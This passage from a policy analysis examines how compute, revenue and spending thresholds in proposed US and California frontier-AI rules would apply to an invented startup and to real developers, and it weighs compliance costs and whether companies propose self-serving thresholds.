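Under a compute threshold alone, Hawthorn would become a covered developer in 2028, when it earns $30 million. This is the company Sacks describes. The June rule would not cover it until 2031, when it passes both financial tests and few people would still call it a startup. Under California's SB 53, Hawthorn would enter the lower tier in 2030 and the upper tier in 2032, because coverage is based on the previous year's revenue.

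The result for the June rule doesn't depend much on the revenue assumption. If revenue only doubled each year, Hawthorn would earn $160 million in 2031 but would still exceed the spending threshold. A startup that raises a lot of money early would be covered sooner. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product. A company like that could spend more than $1 billion a year on research before it had any revenue, and would then be covered as soon as it trained a model above 10^25.

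The updated threshold never covers Hawthorn, because training compute at the frontier grows faster than Hawthorn's. By 2031 Hawthorn is training a model with more operations than any publicly known model has used so far, yet it has no duties. If frontier growth slowed to less than about 1.7-fold a year, the threshold would cover Hawthorn in 2031.

### What coverage costs

Sacks's argument depends on a cost estimate, but EconoTimes reports none from him. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and its record offers only indirect evidence of what compliance costs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and a hundred-page framework could cost much more than a ten-page one. They also note that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management, which should make compliance cheaper for those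 that already have some.

Anthropic's endorsement supports that expectation. In it, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named its own scaling policy and the reports it publishes with each model. If the leading companies already do this, the added cost for them is small. But this also supports Sacks's argument, because a newcomer would have to create the policy, the tests and the reports from scratch.

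A 2021 estimate for the European Commission, by the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners, gives a sense of the fixed part. It put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company without one, and the cost of maintaining it at about €71,000 a year. The estimate covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not frontier models. These amounts would be at most roughly 1 per cent of Hawthorn's 2028 revenue. Testing whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons probably costs much more.

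Fixed costs include writing a safety framework, hiring a lawyer, keeping someone on call to report incidents, and paying an auditor's minimum fee. A company pays about the same for these whether it has 50 employees or 5,000. Other costs grow with the business. A developer that releases ten models a year has more to test than one that releases a single model, and one with 100 million users has more incidents to investigate than one with few users.

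The next table uses illustrative figures of $3 million a year for fixed costs and 1 per cent of AI research spending for variable costs. The last row adds a market leader with $50 billion in revenue and $20 billion in research spending.

| Developer | Fixed cost as share of revenue | Total cost | Total as share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorn in 2028 | 10% | $3.8 million | 4.7% |
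| Hawthorn in 2029 | 3.3% | $5.2 million | 2.4% |
| Hawthorn in 2030 | 1.1% | $8.9 million | 1.5% |
| Hawthorn in 2031 | 0.4% | $19 million | 1.2% |
| Market leader | Under 0.01% | $203 million | 1.0% |

Sacks is right that the burden would be heavier for small companies. In 2028, Hawthorn would pay almost five times as large a share of its research budget as the leader. That might not stop it from competing, because a company that can spend $82 million on research can probably find $3.8 million, though its investors would notice. The outcome depends on the size of the fixed costs, which would hardly matter at $300,000 but could well put it out of business at $20 million.

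Under a fixed cutoff, the problem gets worse over time. In 2026, a compliance cost of $3 million is 12 per cent of the cost of a 10^25 run. By 2031, on the same assumptions about chips, such a run costs about $3.4 million, so a company that trained one model just above the line would pay almost as much for compliance as for the training run. This fall in training costs is the strongest support for the word "eventually" in Sacks's post.

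The draft's weakest safety provisions would keep some of these costs down for startups with little money. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Stricter licensing of auditors would make audits more useful but would probably raise the minimum fee, so a legislature that wants better audits has more reason to exempt small companies or pay for their audits.

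### Ways to update a threshold

Everyone in this dispute has a reason to want a threshold that can change. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. That is also an argument against fixing the threshold at 10^25 in a statute. The June framework provided for a yearly review by a government agency. Hashim calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If Commerce couldn't change the coverage threshold either, only Congress could raise or lower it.

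A legislature can let an agency change the threshold, as the EU has done, or tie the threshold to a formula. An agency can weigh new evidence but may act late or respond to lobbying. The European Commission had not changed its threshold more than two years after the AI Act became law. A formula updates the threshold automatically, but the choice of formula largely determines who is covered.

Whether and when Hawthorn is covered would differ under three formulas for setting the threshold. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would never cover it. A threshold that rises by 49 per cent a year, in step with chip performance per dollar, would keep the cost of crossing it at about $25 million and cover Hawthorn in 2029, one year later than the fixed cutoff. The third formula would lower the threshold to hold performance constant. If developers need half as much compute every eight months to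 reach the same performance, a threshold of 10^25 in 2026 would fall to about 5.5 × 10^22 by 2031. It would cover Hawthorn in 2028, and by 2031 a run at the threshold would cost about $19,000.

That last threshold really would cover most of Silicon Valley, and it best tracks the level of capability that originally worried lawmakers. Sacks and the safety advocates can therefore both ask for regular updates but want opposite changes, since a focus on marginal risk calls for a higher threshold and a focus on capability calls for a lower one. A law that requires an agency to keep the threshold "up to date" without choosing between these aims leaves the agency to decide whether to raise or lower it.

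An early version of SB 1047 tried to combine compute and capability criteria. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also smaller ones that developers could expect to match the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. A developer could claim a limited exemption by determining that its model lacked the dangerous capabilities in question. This would have covered efficient models and spared harmless ones, but a startup would have had to predict its model's performance before training and do some testing to claim the exemption.

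How often the threshold is updated also matters. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of its size in January falls to a fiftieth by December, and to a 250th after two years without an update. More frequent updates would keep the threshold closer to its target but make it harder for a company to plan a training run that takes several months. A law could address this by applying the threshold in force when training starts, and by giving a company that crosses it for the first time a year before the most expensive duties begin.

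Congress could also make the coverage threshold expire. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on AI model development for only three years. Putting the same time limit on the threshold would force Congress to review it. Congress might fail to agree on a new figure, so the law would have to specify whether the old one continued or the duties lapsed. Startups would prefer a lapse, as would any large developer that wanted the law to end.

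## Which companies each proposed rule would bind

Hawthorn is an invented company, so its figures are exact. Real companies publish less, and for some of them the best public figure is an estimate or is several years old. The table below applies six rules to twelve real developers and three typical ones, as of early December 2026. "Covered" means that public figures, or a strong inference from them, put the company over the threshold. "Unclear" means the answer depends on an unpublished figure or an undefined term. The table ignores jurisdiction, so it treats Chinese developers like any others.

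The first column uses the example figures that Anthropic suggested in 2025 and its condition that a company be "building the most capable models", which Anthropic did not quantify. The last column uses the pre-release evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI wants this evaluation "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems".

The well-funded laboratory, which also appears in the comparison of revenue tests, has no revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model using 4 × 10^25 operations. The nonprofit is funded by grants and trains open-source models using up to 5 × 10^24 operations. The small startup uses fewer than 10^23 operations to further train other companies' open-weight models.

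| Developer | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | 10^26 alone | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | $100 million training cost | OpenAI's capability line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Meta | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
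| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
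| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Well-funded laboratory, little revenue | Unclear | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nonprofit open-source developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
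| Small startup that fine-tunes others' models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The compute figures behind the table

The next table gives a high public figure or estimate for each developer and includes a second, newer model for Nvidia. Epoch AI made most of the estimates for models released before 2026. The 2026 figures come from applying the usual formula to what the developers published.

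| Developer | Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimate |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative estimate |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision estimate |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (2025, unreleased) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision estimate |
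| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision estimate |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 6.6 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2026) | 1.0 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and an assumed 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
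| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |

None of these figures puts OpenAI or Google above 10^26, so marking them as covered is an inference. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over that threshold. To cross it since then, OpenAI would have needed less than 60 per cent more compute than it used for GPT-4.5, and Google would have needed to double its 2023 figure. Neither company is short of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic is also speculative, but the company has published a framework for complying with California's SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself over the threshold.

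Meta is harder to place, because the case for putting Muse Spark above 10^26 rests on its performance.

The compute used to train their largest recent models is the figure missing for Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. The total for Microsoft's MAI-1-preview depends on the length of its training run, which isn't known. Amazon wasn't among the seven developers that Epoch AI searched exhaustively for models above 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3-Max, a closed model with more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if more than about 46 billion of those parameters are active.

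Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI all easily pass the revenue tests. The first six each take in more than $100 billion a year, and SpaceXAI can count on the rocket and satellite income of its parent, SpaceX. Spending on Grok 4 probably met Anthropic's spending test almost by itself, since 5 × 10^26 operations cost about $1.3 billion at the middle estimate used earlier. Anthropic clearly passes the revenue tests too. Its share-sale prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which amounts to $500 million in less than six days.

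The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, currently falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations. It trained its open model Olmo 2 32B with a little over 10^24. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a much larger open-source family, but the family's top model has only 23.6 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^25 would have required about 70 trillion training tokens.

### Cells that depend on a definition

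DeepSeek is almost exactly at Anthropic's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent below the threshold. But the formula counts only pre-training and leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in long texts. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and used them to teach the final model. If those specialists wrote a total of 3 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, generating those tokens would alone close the gap. So V4-Pro is probably over the threshold if all of this computation counts, and under it if only pre-training does.

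Even then, Anthropic's 2026 rule would cover DeepSeek only if the company also met one of the financial tests, and DeepSeek publishes no accounts that would show whether it does. Its models may also be moving away from the compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro's while using at most 16 billion active parameters. DeepSeek could train a model of that size on 100 trillion tokens without reaching 10^25 operations.

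Anthropic's rule, which covers companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, clearly covers Nvidia only if past models count. Nvidia passed that threshold in 2024 with Nemotron-4 340B. Its current flagship, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 55 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens, which puts its pre-training compute about a third below the threshold. The rule might still cover Nvidia on the basis of its current models, because Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teacher models for the flagship and their compute might count as well.

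The financial half of the rule leaves unclear which revenue counts as AI-derived. Nvidia earns little from selling models but an enormous amount from selling the chips that run them, and a regulator might or might not count the chip sales. The problem is milder for cloud companies. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $8 billion in six months, flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same dollar could count once for Anthropic and again for the cloud company. Double counting hardly matters for those three, which surely meet the financial test anyway by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but it could determine whether a smaller host meets it.

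Mistral's larger models appear to have passed 10^25 operations, so the 2026 rule would cover the company once it earns more than $500 million a year from AI. Mistral is much further from 10^26 operations. It said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would need more than two and a half years to perform that many operations at 40 per cent of peak speed.

Under a training-cost test, whether a company is covered can depend on the hourly price of chips. Meta used about 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, so training cost more than $100 million only if the market price was above $3.25 per chip-hour. The invented laboratory's model cost $101 million at the middle estimate, which is why its cell is marked "unclear".

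The reach of OpenAI's threshold depends on how many models count as the most capable. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Ranking companies by resources would give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, but ranking them by model performance might give a different five. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) places the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the others Moonshot tested, including Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months, and it is unclear whether that is close enough to count. Nvidia and Mistral seem to fall well outside the threshold. Nvidia describes Nemotron 3 Ultra as level with Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, and its base model as significantly more accurate than Mistral Large 3's.

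### A startup that may have crossed 10^25

The startup row describes a small firm. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a programming tool, is an example of a large one. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after users noticed traces of Kimi and pressed it for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of that model's compute at 85 per cent.

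These shares allow a rough calculation. The figures in *Kimi K2* (2025) put K2's training compute at 3.0 × 10^24 operations. K2.5 is K2 with further training, so this figure understates the base.

| Model | Base model's compute | Cursor's own compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

On these figures, Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 operations only if the law counts Moonshot's and Cursor's compute together, while Composer 2.5 exceeds it on Cursor's compute alone. However, Cursor's share may be measured in chip time rather than operations, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If reinforcement learning ran at 10 per cent of peak speed and Moonshot's pre-training at 25 per cent, Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 would be about 7 × 10^24 operations, and the model's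 total would be just under 10^25.

Cursor is the closest real case to the startups Sacks worries about, but a financial test might not exempt it. The company said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, twice the threshold in Anthropic's 2026 rule. This is a flaw in the test only if one sees Cursor as a startup rather than as a large AI developer that began recently.

Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that raised about $2 billion in 2025, also used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Counting the compute used to generate that data would barely change the compute total, because a model of K2.5's size can generate a trillion tokens with less than 1 per cent of 10^25 operations.

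### Where the rules differ

All six rules cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none covers the nonprofit or the small startup. The choice of rule therefore affects coverage only for the ten developers in between. When OpenAI or Anthropic argues for one of these thresholds over another, it would be covered either way.

Adding a $500 million revenue requirement to a 10^26 cutoff doesn't change any cell in the table. A run of that size costs more than $100 million, and the companies known to have paid for one either have large revenues or belong to a parent company that does. The revenue test would exempt a laboratory like Larch, which crosses 10^26 with investors' money. There may be almost no such companies now, although a few well-funded laboratories without products could soon qualify.

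Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 makes a much larger difference, even with Anthropic's financial tests. Meta goes from unclear to covered, and the laboratory from not covered to covered. Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot go from not covered to unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially Meta" as the companies the 2026 rule would capture. The word "potentially" seems too cautious, since Meta passed 10^25 in 2024, and the list omits the companies whose coverage is most in doubt.

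Each proposal could exempt a direct rival of the company that made it. Anthropic's may exempt Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose free models compete with its paid ones, if their sales and budgets are small enough. OpenAI's may exempt SpaceXAI, which has the largest known training run but might not have one of the most capable models. Microsoft's preferred cutoff of 10^26 would exempt Mistral's and Nvidia's known models but not Google's. Anthropic's two rules and OpenAI's proposal clearly cover the companies that proposed them, while Microsoft's might not cover Microsoft.

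### What the other large developers have said

Google has said more about which level of government should regulate AI than about which companies the rules should cover. Just Security's March 2025 roundup of comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan quotes Google's support for federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". Google also wanted developers to explain how they trained a model, and the companies deploying it to be responsible for misuse in their own products. Like Meta's proposal, this would shift duties from a few developers to their many customers. The roundup gives no compute or revenue figure from Google.

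The evidence is thinner for the other four companies, Amazon, SpaceX, Nvidia and Mistral. All four signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, which proposes no coverage threshold, but they may have asked for one elsewhere. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, wrote in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, and xAI released a model well above the bill's 10^26 cutoff six months later. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in 2023 that the EU should regulate AI products instead of the models underneath them. In 2025 he joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act.

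### Do companies propose lines that suit them?

The accusation that companies propose self-serving thresholds can refer to two motives, which often lead to opposite rules. A company might want to minimise its own duties, in which case it should ask for a threshold it doesn't meet. It might instead accept duties in order to burden rivals that would find them harder to bear.

| Company | What it asked for | To minimise its own duties | To burden its rivals |
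|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 10^25 plus a financial test | No binding rule | 10^25 with no financial test |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Evaluation of the most capable models, with no figure | Voluntary evaluation | A low fixed figure |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 10^26 instead of 10^25 in the EU | 10^26 or higher | Keep 10^25 |
| Meta, 2024 | No compute cutoff; standard evaluations and duties on users | No compute cutoff | Keep 10^26 |

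Anthropic's proposed coverage threshold fits neither motive well. When it suggested a threshold of $100 million in revenue in July 2025, it had just earned $1.2 billion in six months. Its later increase to $500 million exempted other companies but not itself. The rest of its framework would have mixed effects on Anthropic. Fines would rise with global revenue, which is bad for a large company, and compliance would give no protection from lawsuits. But covered developers would also get channels for reporting attempts to copy their models through distillation, both to the government agency and to one another. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in those channels because it sells access to closed models.

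OpenAI comes closer to minimising its duties, since the evaluators it proposed could neither block a release nor delay it past a deadline. It also wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs a new evaluation, which would suit a company that updates its products often. Khan adds that OpenAI could benefit from the timing, because Congress could override state laws immediately, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors would take years to develop, so for a while neither system might work. However, OpenAI asked for compulsory evaluations and audits that would apply to it. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, about two months after OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have given developers a partial one.

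Microsoft's request best fits the first motive, since its own new model would probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Microsoft also sold other companies' models, so it gained from lighter duties on them. But when it asked for a higher cutoff, the existing one covered many of its competitors and none of its own known models.

In March 2024, none of Meta's models was close to the 10^26 threshold, and the rule would probably have reached OpenAI and Google first. A company that wanted to burden its rivals should have welcomed the rule, but Meta opposed it. Its opposition is equally consistent with wanting to protect the larger models it was planning and with believing what it said about compute.

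A critic can attribute almost any proposal to self-interest after the fact, by saying that a company that exempts itself is avoiding regulation and one that covers itself is trying to hurt smaller firms. The accusation is more informative when it includes a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as that a company will change its preferred threshold when its own models cross it.

A match between a company's proposal and its interests also doesn't prove motive, because beliefs and interests can have the same cause. People who worry about dangerous models are more likely to join a company founded on that worry, and more likely to build testing into its products. The company then sincerely favours testing rules and also finds them cheap to obey. Nolan gives an example from Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warns investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety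 mission, might lose morale or leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. Supporting regulation may therefore help Anthropic keep its staff even if its leaders support it on principle. Its seven founders also hold most of the voting power, so they could choose a policy that costs shareholders money.

People with less at stake have reached similar conclusions on their own. Arnold and Bernardo, who worked at a think tank, defended compute thresholds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, who had no model to sell, argued for coverage tests based on spending. A proposal's merits have to be judged separately from its proposer's motives, but the proposer's interests are a good reason to check its definitions closely.

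### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

Anthropic could profit from its proposed rule even though, as its defenders point out, the rule covers Anthropic too. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, and some of their customers switch to the company.

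The gain can be written as a simple condition:

sales that rivals lose × share that switches to the proposer × profit margin > proposer's added cost

Suppose a rule costs Anthropic an extra $200 million a year, about what the market leader paid in the earlier example, and Anthropic keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar of sales. It would need $500 million in new sales to break even, or about 1.5 per cent of a year's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. If half of the customers who left a rival chose Anthropic, rivals would have to lose $1 billion in sales because of the rule. The extra cost to Anthropic may be much lower than $200 million, because it already does much of the testing its framework would require. Anthropic may also gain without taking rivals' customers, because it has used its support for regulation to distinguish itself from competitors, according to The Next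 Web.

The 2026 rule could give Anthropic an advantage over rivals that would pay more to comply. OpenAI and Google have comparable budgets and already run similar tests, so Anthropic would gain little advantage over them. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies, but the rule exempts them, which gives them an advantage over Anthropic. The rule would burden two groups of rivals most: companies just past the financial thresholds, as Mistral may soon be, and open-weight developers, which can't restrict a model once they have published it.

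Moonshot could be in both groups, and it already competes with Anthropic for customers. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. If a rule with a 10^25 threshold forced Moonshot to delay or withhold an open model, Anthropic would probably sell more. Exempting open-weight developers would remove that advantage, but it would also leave K3 and its successors untested. Anthropic's refusal to offer an exemption therefore fits the commercial and safety explanations equally well.

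The financial test is better evidence because the two explanations differ on it. Dropping the test would raise costs for small competitors but bring few additional models under the rule that are likely to be dangerous.
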